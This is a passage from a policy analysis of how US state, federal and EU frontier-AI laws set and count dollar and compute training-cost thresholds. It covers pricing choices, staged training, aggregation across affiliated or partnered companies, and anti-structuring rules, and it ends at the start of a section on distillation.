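A fair objection to market pricing is that it measures the size of the computation in dollars and reveals little about the developer's budget. If the purpose of a dollar test is to spare developers that can't afford to comply, the developer that spent $70 million has a better claim to be spared than the table suggests. Market pricing can also understate what a developer spent. A company that signed a long contract when prices were at their peak might spend $120 million on a run that counts as $90 million by the time it starts.

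### How far own cost and cloud price differ

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated that training cost about $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, counting energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. In the same year, Stanford University's AI Index, working with Epoch AI, used cloud prices and estimated much higher costs of about $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra.

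The cloud figure is therefore about twice the developer's own cost for GPT-4 and more than six times for Gemini Ultra. Part of the difference is probably that Google trained Gemini Ultra on chips of its own design and did not pay another company's profit margin on them. These are outside estimates, and neither company has published its chip-hours. If they are roughly right, the choice of price would matter more than almost any other drafting choice. Under a rule like Michigan's, Gemini Ultra alone would have taken Google past $100 million at cloud prices, but would have used up less than a third of that amount at Google's own cost.

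Rental prices in 2026 suggest that the gap is still wide for developers that signed contracts early. 中财网 reported a price of $1.70 an hour for H100s rented for a year, at which 70.2 million chip-hours would cost $119 million. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53, which would bring the cost of the same hours to $248 million.

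### What the rule leaves open

The estimated cost also depends on the kind of price used. In the October article, the median of $3.53 came from 36 advertised rates, while an index of completed rentals from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, stood at $2.74. EconoTimes cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because they use different data and time periods. Still, a developer could find both on the same day, and the 10^26-operation H100 run would cost $248 million at the first price and $192 million at the second. New York's word "published" suggests advertised rates, though a developer could argue that an index of completed rentals is published too.

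The price also depends on the rental contract. A cloud company may offer a chip on demand, reserved for a year or more, or at a lower price on the condition that it can take the chip back at any time. Reserved prices best match a large training run, which needs thousands of chips together for weeks or months, but the rates on public websites are often for on-demand use. These prices can also change by different amounts. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, using figures from the price-tracking firm Silicon Data, reported that spot prices (for immediate rental) of Nvidia's B200 chip rose 28% from May to November 2026, while prices for 12-month contracts rose 22% and 24-month contracts 14%.

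None of the clauses specifies which chip to price. In EconoTimes' November figures, an H100 cost $2.95 an hour, an H200 $6.88, a B200 $9.52 and a B300 $10.85. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so at equal utilisation, 10^26 operations would cost $483 million on H200s and $207 million on H100s. New York's clause refers to the compute "used" in the final run, which suggests pricing the chips the developer trained on. SB 1047's "quantity of computing power" is looser, and a developer that trained on H200s might have argued for pricing the same number of operations at H100 rates, which would have cut its counted cost by more than half.

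The method of averaging can be just as important. Suppose ten small providers charge $1.30 an hour for an H100, and two large ones, which together sell 80% of the chip-hours, charge $2.50. The simple average is $1.50, the median is $1.30, and the average weighted by volume is $2.26. At those prices, a run of 70.2 million chip-hours would cost $105 million, $91 million or $159 million respectively. The weighted average best reflects what customers pay, but a developer could calculate it only by knowing how much each provider sold.

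Some chips have no rental market. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page lists the firm's rental indexes for five Nvidia chips and one from AMD. A company that trains on chips designed for its own use won't find a price there. If it also rents those chips to customers, as Google does, the only published price may be its own. One solution is to convert the work into hours on a comparable chip that others rent. The law would then need to specify whether "comparable" refers to peak speed or to speed in actual training, since a chip may train more slowly than its peak speed suggests.

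Better price data would settle some of this. In August, Dina (2026) wrote in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the H100 had no published price and that two companies could pay very different rates for identical capacity without knowing it. "Published price" here means a common reference price, since individual providers do advertise rates. The same month, CME Group (2026), a large derivatives exchange, announced plans for futures tied to H100 and B200 rental indexes, pending regulatory review. 吳 (2026) reports in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* that S&P Global launched daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips on 1 December, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible use.

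A legislature could name one of these indexes, but it would have to choose carefully. Ornn's price for a B200 in early December was 35% higher than SemiAnalysis's. According to 吳, the new S&P assessments leave out reserved contracts, the kind of rental that best fits a large training run. It would be simpler for a regulator to publish its own price for each common chip every quarter, with a conversion rule for other chips. All developers would have to use these prices, even if they disagreed with them.

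The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), describes a version of SB 1047 that would have required operators of large computing clusters to publish uniform price schedules, while still allowing discounts for universities, public bodies and non-commercial researchers. The clause was intended to ensure fair access and did not say how to calculate an average price, but the published schedules would have given developers a firmer basis for calculating one.

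### What "reasonably assessed" would require

SB 1047 and the RAISE Act left these choices to the developer, provided that it assessed prices reasonably. Neither text defined "reasonably", and no court has interpreted it in this setting. In ordinary legal use, the word sets an objective standard, so the developer's method has to be one that a sensible person in its position could have used, and a sincere belief in the resulting figure isn't enough.

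An average market price should probably, at a minimum, be based on the chips used, the correct date and rates from a fair range of providers. The contract type should resemble the one a customer would need for such a run. A developer that took the cheapest interruptible rate from one small provider would struggle to call it an average market price. It would also look bad if a developer switched between advertised prices and completed rentals from one model to the next, choosing the lower figure each time. A careful company would write down its method before training, calculate the cost under the main alternatives and explain its choice if the results fell on both sides of $100 million.

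Even then, the standard leaves a range of acceptable answers. If the two October measures of H100 prices are both reasonable, a run that uses 32 million chip-hours could be valued at $88 million using completed rentals or $113 million using advertised rates. Under the New York wording, the state would have to show that $88 million was unreasonable, perhaps because the Act refers to published prices. Showing that $113 million was the better estimate would not be enough.

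Michigan's bill omits the phrase, which shifts the risk of a wrong estimate to the developer. A court would decide what the prevailing price was, and a company that had carefully estimated its cost at $98 million could still turn out to be covered. That gives developers near the threshold a reason to comply in case they are wrong. It is also harder on honest developers, since the bill offers no official price and no protection for a good-faith mistake.

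Defenders of a self-assessed price can reply that the choice of price affects only developers near the threshold, and for the largest companies they are right. The two October measures differ by 29%, so the choice between them matters only for runs that cost between $100 million and $129 million at the higher price. A developer with a $500 million run would need a price 80% lower to get down to the threshold, which no reasonable method would produce. Most small companies are just as far below the threshold, and Inside Global Tech interpreted SB 1047's dollar figure as designed to exclude their models.

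But the disputed zone is wider than the price gap alone would make it, because the choice of price compounds the effect of choosing what to count. The invented project in the previous section used $150 million of compute, of which $94 million went on the final run, including reinforcement learning. If those amounts are at advertised prices, switching to the prices of completed rentals lowers the final run to $73 million, less than half of the original $150 million. The threshold would then exempt some developers with budgets well above the level its drafters had in mind.

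Whether a run crosses the threshold also depends on market prices. At late 2026 prices, a run of 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic costs at least twice the threshold on either chip, and only the 8-bit run on B200s comes close to it. If the B200 rental price returned to $2.63, the 16-bit run would cost $81 million. Developers could then go well past 10^26 operations before the cost test applied, and whether they were covered would again depend on which price they chose.

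## Staged and continued training

A single training run that costs $135 million puts its developer over a $100 million threshold. If the developer builds the same model in three runs of $45 million each, it crosses the threshold only if the law counts their combined cost. This matters more now that developers do much of their training after the first large run.

### When two runs make one model

Besides fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, developers can use continued pre-training or model expansion to train a finished model further. Continued pre-training uses the same method as the main run to train the model on additional broad data. Model expansion adds untrained weights to a trained model, so the larger model starts out partly trained.

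The boundaries between these methods are unclear. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that pre-training and fine-tuning rely on the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. A $45 million run on general text could be called either. If a law counted one and not the other, the developer's choice of label could decide whether the $45 million counted.

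A more reliable test is whether the second run starts from the weights that the first one produced. If it does, both runs trained the same model. If it starts from random weights, the result is a new model, even if the developer uses the same code and data and sells it under the same name.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a similar approach for the EU AI Act. They treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the same provider (roughly, the company that puts the model on the market) as part of that model, even after release. If a provider merges the weights of several models, or starts a new model from old weights, the compute used to produce those weights also counts.

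Counting a base model's cost toward every model trained from it can count the same spending twice. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on a base model and then trains two products from it for $45 million each. Each product cost $105 million to train, including the base model. Those two figures add up to $210 million, but the developer spent only $150 million. A threshold for single models can use the $105 million figure for both products, but a company-wide total should include the base model only once.

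### Why developers train in stages

Developers have ordinary engineering reasons to train a model in stages. They may want to test a base model before spending more on it, wait for new chips or data, or update a model that customers already use. A later stage can also improve a model more than using the same compute for a longer first run. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably built on it with less than 10% additional compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. Part of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer before answering, but Epoch AI estimates that using the same additional compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

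Some developers now update their models so often that the stages of training are hard to separate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, warns that frequent updates make it difficult to distinguish a new model from a modified one, and that continuous training makes it unclear what counts as a single run.

Training in stages is therefore no evidence that a developer meant to avoid a law. A regulator would need more, such as emails showing that managers split a planned run after seeing a cost forecast. It is easier to write a counting rule that gives the same total however the developer divides the work, because nobody has to prove intent.

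### One model under four counting rules

Suppose a developer trains a model in three stages, each starting from the previous stage's weights. Each stage uses 4 × 10^25 operations and costs $45 million, in line with late-2026 prices for 8-bit training on B200 chips. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations and $135 million, so the model passes both 10^26 operations and $100 million during the third stage.

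| Counting rule | What counts in the example | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Final run only (RAISE Act as passed) | $45 million | No |
| Separate trigger for modifications (SB 1047) | Each stage on its own, on the narrower reading | Probably not |
| Rolling 12-month total (Michigan HB 4668) | $135 million if the stages are close together, $90 million if they are spread out | Depends on the timing |
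| Original run plus later modifications (SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act) | 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Yes, from the third stage |

The RAISE Act as passed counts only the final run, so the developer counts $45 million and could add more stages of the same size without counting more. The state's best reply would be that the three stages were one run. Long runs stop for hardware faults and resume from a saved copy of the weights, and nobody would call each restart a new run. But the New York State Senate's text didn't define a run, and a gap of several months followed by training on new data looks less like a pause in one run.

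**A separate trigger for modifications.** SB 1047 also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The second and third stages in the example both exceed those figures. However, the bill's text, as AGORA reproduces it, defines fine-tuning as further training of a covered model or a derivative of one. The first stage cost only $45 million, so it did not produce a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning a model below the threshold would apparently not have counted.

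The bill could also reasonably be read to cover the example. If further training of an uncovered model was not "fine-tuning" under the bill, it may have counted as training. The main trigger applied to any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and the example meets that description by the end of the third stage. Because the bill was vetoed, no court will settle the question, but a law copied from it would have the same ambiguity.

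The $10 million figure also created a problem for models that were already covered. A developer could split a $45 million modification into five of $9 million each, and the bill had no rule for adding them up. A copy fine-tuned for more than $10 million, but with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, became a "covered model derivative", and the original developer's safety duties extended to it. But under the bill's wording, a copy fine-tuned for $9 million was neither a derivative nor a newly covered model. A court might have avoided this result by treating the five modifications as one, or by holding that the modified copy was still the original covered model.

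At the example's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $34 million. Whether a modification produced a newly covered model would therefore have depended on the operation count, and the $10 million figure would mainly have separated derivatives from copies outside the bill.

The Michigan Legislature's bill adds up compute costs over the previous 12 months, so it doesn't have to define a run. If the developer completes all three stages within half a year, the total is $135 million. If it instead trains in January and February, then in August and September, and then in March and April of the following year, no 12-month period contains more than two stages, and the total never exceeds $90 million.

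This delays the developer by about ten months, which is a long time in AI. A rolling period is also harder to get around than a fixed one. If the law used calendar years, a developer could spend $90 million in November and December and another $90 million in January and February, and stay under the threshold in both years.

Michigan's bill limits only how fast a developer can spend without being covered. At just under $100 million a year, a company could put almost $500 million into successive versions of one model over five years and stay outside the bill. A covered developer would also drop out a year after it stopped training, even if people were still using its model.

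The bill applies to a person that "has developed", within the preceding 12 months, models whose compute cost at least $100 million. The quoted words could also mean that the developer must have finished the models in that period, regardless of when it spent the money. The whole $135 million would then count at the end of the third stage, so spreading out the stages would not avoid the threshold. A drafter who wants that result should state it, because the bill's reference to prices "at the time the computing power was used" doesn't settle which reading is correct.

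California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act add the stages together, but they count operations, not dollars. The definition that the California Department of Technology quotes from SB 53 starts with the original run and adds any later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, and "other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. Under both laws, the model in the example becomes a frontier model during its third stage. If the clause counted dollars, the model's cost would be $135 million.

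These laws can also apply before training passes the threshold, because a frontier developer includes a person who has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass it. A company that planned all three stages from the start would therefore be a frontier developer during the first stage. A company that decided on the third stage only after seeing the results of the second would become a frontier developer later.

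The definition's weak point is the phrase "the developer applies", which may exclude stages that other companies carry out. The word "material" is also open to argument, because a developer could describe a series of small changes as immaterial. That would be harder with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the definition lists by name.

The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act has almost the same clause but refers to any "other substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. That definition doesn't suit a count of training compute, since releasing weights involves no training. Continued pre-training might not qualify unless it counts as fine-tuning. The bill would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to issue criteria, which could resolve the uncertainty.

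### How five $95 million models added up to zero

The aggregate test in the RAISE Act as passed, which required over $100 million in total spending, did little to guard against dividing up the work, because the total included only models that already qualified as frontier models. Except for distilled models, a model qualified only if its own final run cost over $100 million.

A developer that trained five models at $95 million each would have spent $475 million, yet its total under the Act would have been zero. A developer with a single $101 million model that used enough operations would have been covered. If each of the five models had continued from the weights of the previous one, the fifth would have been the product of $475 million of training and still have been outside the law.

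The New York State Senate's first draft had the same aggregate threshold and also required at least one frontier model to have cost more than $5 million. Michigan's bill uses the same two figures but adds up spending on all foundation models, which are broadly trained models that can do many kinds of task. It would count $475 million in spending for the five models if the developer trained them within 12 months.

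One possible defence of New York's version is that the law was about frontier models, and five smaller models may be less dangerous than one large one. That could justify leaving the smaller models outside the law, but not leaving their costs out of the aggregate test, which was supposed to measure how much the developer had spent. The test would have worked better if the total had included every model above a low cost floor, such as $5 million, and counted any shared stage once.

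### How much further training should count

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote about a now-defunct federal executive order that set a threshold of 10^26 operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. They worried that a developer could take a model below the threshold and train it further on general data, so that the two runs together passed the threshold but neither did alone. They propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model, whether in one instance or in total.

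The figure comes from the smallest improvement that they think an observer could reliably detect. They put the random variation in a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors, at about 1%, so a fall of 2% is very unlikely to be chance. They then use a scaling law, a formula that relates compute to loss. In the version they use, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15, so the compute needed for a 2% fall is:

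0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original amount

That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%. In the three-stage example, the second stage uses as much compute as the first, and the third uses half as much as the first two combined, so both later stages would count in full. The rule also handles the five $9 million modifications, because it adds them up. A developer near the threshold could still add almost $15 million of fine-tuning to a $100 million model without counting it.

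The 15% figure comes from pre-training, but other methods can improve a model with much less compute. By Epoch AI's estimate, the training that turned GPT-4o into o1-high would probably have stayed below the cut-off. So would the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, the first version of DeepSeek's R1. By DeepSeek's figures, that reinforcement learning took under 4% as many chip-hours as training V3, the model it started from. Epoch AI reports that it raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a fine-tuning method that brought large gains with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

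A 15% cut-off would therefore miss some of the most important improvements, which is a serious weakness if the law is meant to find dangerous capabilities. The omission matters less in a dollar test for identifying big spenders, because the excluded spending is small compared with the cost of the original model.

The European Commission uses a higher figure to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result as its provider. The changes must have taken more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the cut-off is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for the most advanced category. A company that exceeds the cut-off when modifying a model in that category has to notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

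The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the one-third rule is meant to exclude most fine-tuning, so that companies can build on existing models without taking on a provider's full duties. A developer that continues training its own model cannot use the rule, since the guidelines count all the stages as one model from the start. The guidelines are less clear about an outside company that makes two changes of 30% each, because the criterion refers to compute used for "the modification" and includes no rule for adding several together. The guidelines are also not binding.

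### Model expansion

Expansion saves compute because the larger model doesn't have to learn everything from the beginning. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which it saved between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch. In one, the expanded models needed about half the compute to match ordinary ones, and training the small model they grew from took 1% of the total. Many of these experiments used small, older language models such as BERT and GPT-2, so the savings at frontier scale could be quite different.

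A developer using the technique might spend $60 million on a small model and $70 million on expanding it, and count the two separately against the threshold. A cumulative rule solves this if it treats the expanded model as a continuation of the small one. The phrase "other material modifications" probably covers this, but the European guidelines are clearer because they expressly include weights used to start a new model.

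In the other case, the developer counts everything correctly, but the total is still below the threshold because expansion made training cheaper. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models from 10^26 operations to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 if lawmakers want to account for the largest savings. Scaling a $100 million threshold by the same ratios would give $50 million or $20 million.

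That proposal is harder to justify for a dollar threshold. A developer that gets $100 million worth of performance for $50 million has saved money, just as it would have with a better algorithm or cleaner data. Lowering the threshold for only one efficient technique would encourage developers to use a different one. If lawmakers worry that models in general are becoming more capable for the same money, they could lower the threshold for all of them.

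### The objection about minor updates

Critics of cumulative counting can argue that it captures minor updates, and Pistillo and Villalobos raise a version of this objection themselves. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, and by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models, too many for any regulator to follow.

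Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a small firm that spends $50,000 adapting a large model does not become a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. The compute count therefore matters mainly to the company that trained the original, which should already know how much compute it has used.

The amended RAISE Act requires a transparency report only for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, so a company does not have to repeat its paperwork for every update. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. This gives them some discretion over when to report again, but not over whether the law applies to them.

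The objection is strongest for a model that stays in use for years. If a developer trains a model for $60 million and then spends $1 million a month on small updates, the model would reach $100 million under a cumulative dollar rule after 40 months, even if no single update had changed it much. A 15% cut-off would not prevent this, because the updates together would pass $9 million within ten months. Ignoring small updates would bring back the problem of the five $9 million modifications.

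A legislature could reasonably accept that the developer in this example comes under the law, since by then it has spent over $100 million on one model. But the legislature should at least make sure that the developer can tell in advance when it will cross the threshold. The European guidelines do this by having providers estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run and, if the estimate is below the threshold, keep monitoring the compute for the rest of the model's lifecycle.

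## Splitting the work among companies

Three different companies could also each carry out one of the $45 million stages in the last section's example. A law that adds the stages together then has to settle which company trained the model and whose spending counts. The answer depends on whether the companies are subsidiaries of one group, independent partners under a contract, or unrelated firms that each build on a model another has released openly.

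### Who trains and who pays

Under the RAISE Act as passed, a $140 million run could produce a frontier model no matter who paid for it. But a large developer had to be a "person" that had spent over $100 million. Two companies that split the cost equally would each have spent $70 million, so the Act would cover them only if they counted as one person.

Under a contract, one company can train a model while another pays for it. If a customer pays a contractor $140 million to train a model to the customer's design, a court would probably hold that the customer had trained the model through the contractor. That conclusion would have been harder to reach under California's SB 1047, which defined the developer as the person that "performs the initial training", a phrase that sounds like it means the contractor. A drafter could avoid the problem by covering anyone who trains a model or pays another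 company to do so.

### "Acting in concert"

The New York State Senate's 2025 text defined a person to include companies, partnerships, joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". SB 1047 used the same words, and the amended RAISE Act keeps them. If the two companies that shared the $140 million run were such a group, they would together be a large developer.

None of the three texts defines the phrase. In ordinary legal use it means something like following a common plan, which a joint training contract would show. The phrase can cover partners with no shared ownership, and perhaps those with only an unwritten understanding. It shouldn't cover unconnected companies that happen to use the same open model.

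It is less clear that legislators meant the phrase to combine companies' spending, because it looks like stock drafting language. The California Government Code's *Section 82047* (2025), part of the state's campaign-finance law, defines "person" almost identically. But that law has a separate rule, *Government Code section 82015.5*, that combines a majority owner's contributions with those of the companies it owns. A developer could argue that this rule would be largely unnecessary if the definition of a person already combined contributions. New York could reply that the words must have some effect, and that two companies training one model under one contract are the clearest case for applying them.

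Even with a generous reading, the three-stage model's counted cost under the Act as passed would have been $45 million. A threshold needs a rule for adding up costs across training runs as well as one for adding them up across companies.

### Affiliates

Subsidiaries of one group are the easiest case in principle, since one parent directs them all. The New York State Senate's amended Act defines an affiliate as a person that directly or indirectly controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. But the Act uses this definition for its revenue test, which classes a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A group therefore can't avoid that classification by putting its AI lab in a subsidiary with no revenue.

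The definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention affiliates. It depends on the computing power that the person itself "has used, or intends to use". If three subsidiaries each carry out one training stage of 4 × 10^25 operations, the finished model has taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but each subsidiary has used less than half of the required amount. The group's revenue then makes no difference, because no member is a frontier developer.

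New York would have to argue that subsidiaries following their parent's plan are a group acting in concert, which is plausible on the facts. The group's lawyers would answer that the legislature counted affiliates together when measuring revenue but chose not to when measuring compute. They could not have made that argument under the original Act, which did not define affiliates. Adding "together with its affiliates" to the definition of a frontier developer would end the dispute.

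The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act combines affiliates' spending as well as their revenue. Two subsidiaries that each spend $600 million on AI development over 36 months would total $1.2 billion, above the bill's lower spending threshold. Two unrelated partners with the same budgets would each stay below it, and the bill's definitions contain no "acting in concert" clause that would combine their spending. As in New York, the bill counts affiliates only after some entity has qualified as a frontier developer.

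The federal definition also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this includes a grandparent company but excludes a direct parent. A court would probably reject a reading that left out the most common relationship in a corporate group, but inserting "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would remove the doubt.

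### Equal owners and cloud investors

Neither New York's definitions nor the federal ones explain what control means. This hardly matters for a wholly owned subsidiary, but it does for a joint venture with two equal owners, where neither can decide alone.

The original RAISE Act covers a joint venture that itself trains a frontier model and spends over $100 million on it. No aggregation is needed, because the Act's definition of a person names joint ventures. Under the amended Act, coverage may depend on whether the owners' revenue counts. A new venture might have no revenue of its own, while its two equal owners have $2 billion each. The venture's revenue for the test is then $4 billion if a 50% stake counts as control, and zero if it does not.

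Existing California laws differ on whether two equal owners control a company. The campaign-finance rule on majority owners requires more than 50%, so it doesn't cover equal owners. A regulation from the state's campaign-finance agency, FPPC (2006), treats an owner with 50% or more as a controlling owner. *Financial Code section 31048* defines "person", for deciding who controls a company, to include any combination of persons acting in concert, so two equal owners can control a venture jointly.

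New York's law may reach the same result without stating it explicitly. An affiliate is a "person" that controls another, and a person can be a group acting in concert, so two owners that run a venture together could count as one controlling person. Nobody has tested that reading in court. The federal bill refers to entities instead, which doesn't allow that reading, so it would be safer for the bill to state that a 50% owner has control.

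Suppose a start-up gets most of its funding from a cloud company, which gives it cloud credits in return for 30% of its shares. The start-up uses the credits to train a model, and the training would cost $120 million at market prices. Under a market-price rule, the start-up passes the $100 million threshold even if no other company's spending is counted. Under the FRONTIER Act, its tier can depend on whether the investor controls it. With $60 million in revenue and $700 million in AI spending over three years, the start-up alone is below the lower tier. If the cloud company controls it and has revenue and AI spending in the tens of billions, the start-up is in the upper tier and faces continuing outside assessment.

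A 30% stake alone usually wouldn't amount to control, but a regulator would have to weigh it together with any right to appoint directors or veto major decisions. Being the start-up's only supplier of compute should not be enough to establish control, or cloud companies would become affiliates of their own customers. A say in what the start-up trains, or rights in the model, would be stronger evidence.

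### Models sold before they are finished

Under the RAISE Act as passed, when a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the buyer became the large developer, even if it had never trained a model. A seller that kept a licence to use the model remained responsible.

The clause sensibly put the duties on the company that could decide what happened to the model. But the buyer might be a new company with few assets, and the state could struggle to collect a penalty of up to $10 million from it. If the seller continued to run the model in practice, the state could argue that it had kept some of the rights or the two companies were acting in concert.

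The clause applied only to frontier models, so it did not cover a model sold before it reached the thresholds. Suppose company A trains a base model for $80 million, using 7 × 10^25 operations, and sells it outright. Company B then spends $50 million on the last stage, using 5 × 10^25 operations. The total is $130 million and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, but the original Act covers neither company, because the model was below both thresholds when A sold it and B's final run cost only $50 million.

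Under the amended Act, the finished model is probably a frontier model, since the count includes the original training run. But neither company has used 10^26 operations on its own, so there may be no frontier developer for the duties to apply to. An ordinary sale would be weak evidence that A and B acted in concert, while a contract for A to build the base model to B's specification, for B to finish, would be much stronger evidence.

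The European Commission's one-third rule handles this case better, because B's stage used 71% as much compute as the base model, which makes B responsible for the result. The FRONTIER Act would probably count the price B paid as AI development spending, although that price could be far from what A spent on training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count what a developer obtains through purchases and partnerships, using reasonable estimates where the developer can't get exact figures. A legislature could go further and require the seller of an unfinished model to tell the buyer how much the model cost to train, and the buyer would add that amount to its own training cost.

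### Open release as a hand-off

Company A could instead publish the base model's weights for free, and Company B could download them and finish the model. Casper and colleagues support exempting resources that a developer gets free from others, partly because the original cost is often impossible to trace.

To stop developers from using the exemption for their own models, they suggest that regulators keep counting anything the same developer released openly recently, for example in the six months before it began developing the new model. Their definition of a developer can include several legal entities in a formal partnership, so A's release would still count if B finished the model under a contract with A.

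The rule is stricter than it may look because the six months are measured from the start of development, which is defined to include preparing data. If a company releases a base model in January and begins collecting data for the next stage in May, the base model still counts, even if training starts in September. A company that did no work on the next stage until August could leave the base model out, but that is a long wait, during which rivals would have the $80 million model. A company that planned to publish its weights anyway would give up much less by releasing the model openly.

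An informal understanding between companies is harder to regulate. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers companies that split the work through open releases only if those companies have a contract. The phrase "acting in concert" could also cover informal understandings, but a regulator would need evidence of one, such as payments between the companies or proof that B had the weights before A published them.

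Adding companies' costs together is hard to justify when the companies have no connection. Five unrelated companies might each spend $30 million training successive versions of an open model. The last version would reflect $150 million of training, but no company would have spent more than $30 million or had any say over the others. A dollar threshold meant for big spenders should not cover them. If legislators worry about what the last version can do, they need a test based on the model, such as the total operations used to train it.

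### Structuring

Banking law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Some customers split cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim (2023) apply the term to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They warn that developers could break a large computing project into smaller ones that each fall below a reporting threshold, and they want cloud companies to watch for one customer posing as several.

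The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it a crime to structure a transaction, or help someone else do so, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten in aggravated cases. According to *Structuring*, a page in the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual for prosecutors, Congress created the offence in 1986 after several appeal courts found that structuring was not a crime. In 1994, the Supreme Court held in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, so prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the reporting rules.

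An anti-structuring rule therefore depends on purpose, whereas an affiliate rule depends on control. The two can give opposite results.

| Arrangement | Affiliate rule | Anti-structuring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiaries of one group divide a project for engineering reasons | Adds their spending | Does not apply |
| Unrelated partners divide a project to stay under the threshold | Does not add their spending | Applies |
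| Subsidiaries of one group train unrelated models | Adds their spending, if the law uses a company-wide total | Does not apply |
| A stranger continues training an open model | Does not add the companies' spending | Does not apply |

The purpose of splitting would be harder to prove for AI training than for cash transactions, since companies often have ordinary reasons to train in stages or share a project. An anti-structuring rule would also have to exclude a developer that plans a smaller run, because it has not divided anything. The RAISE Act as passed had no anti-structuring rule, so splitting work between partners purely to stay under the threshold would have been avoidance, unless the partners were one person under the Act.

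Banks also combine some deposits without asking about purpose. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the U.S. Treasury's financial-crime bureau, tells them to presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. Banks drop that presumption if, for example, the businesses share staff and an address or repeatedly pay each other's expenses. If two such businesses deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day, the bank reports $11,000. For AI companies, comparable signs could include shared researchers, shared chips, or access to each other's unreleased weights.

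### What broad aggregation costs

A rule based on control alone can group companies that work independently of each other. Suppose an investment fund controls two rival labs that have each spent $600 million on AI. The FRONTIER Act would add their spending together, so each lab would need the other's figures to determine its own status, and competition law might restrict what they could share. The California Government Code has an exception for commonly owned entities that decide on their contributions independently. A similar exception would suit the two labs, but companies should have to prove their independence, since every group near a threshold would have a reason to claim the exception.

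Language that treats companies "acting in concert" as one "person" can make a minor partner responsible for a major project. A small lab that contributes $5 million to a $140 million run might belong to the "person" that owes a penalty of up to $10 million. The RAISE Act as passed didn't specify which member of a group had to write and publish the safety protocol. The problem is harder for a crowdsourced run, in which hundreds of volunteers may lend their chips. Casper and colleagues leave such projects to more detailed standards. One workable solution is for the partners to name a lead developer, which would carry the duties as long as the others gave it accurate cost figures.

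The original Act exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research, but it did not specify whether their share of a joint project counts toward the training cost. If a university contributes $40 million of compute and a company $70 million, the total is $110 million with the university's share and $70 million without it. Counting the university's share seems better, because the company would then have no reason to move part of its training to a campus, and the university would still keep its exemption.

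The amended Act limits the exemption to Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium, and universities in New York State. A university elsewhere that joined a large training project with a company could therefore be part of a frontier developer. The revenue test would not necessarily exclude it, because the test covers gross revenue of any kind, and many research universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals.

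## Distillation from a larger model

Without a partner or another model's weights, a company can still benefit from someone else's training by buying ordinary access to a large model, collecting its answers and training a smaller model on them. This is called distillation, and the large model is the teacher and the small one the student. If a law counts only the student's own training, a student that gets much of its ability from a teacher that cost $300 million to train may have a counted cost of $10 million.

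### How a student learns from a teacher

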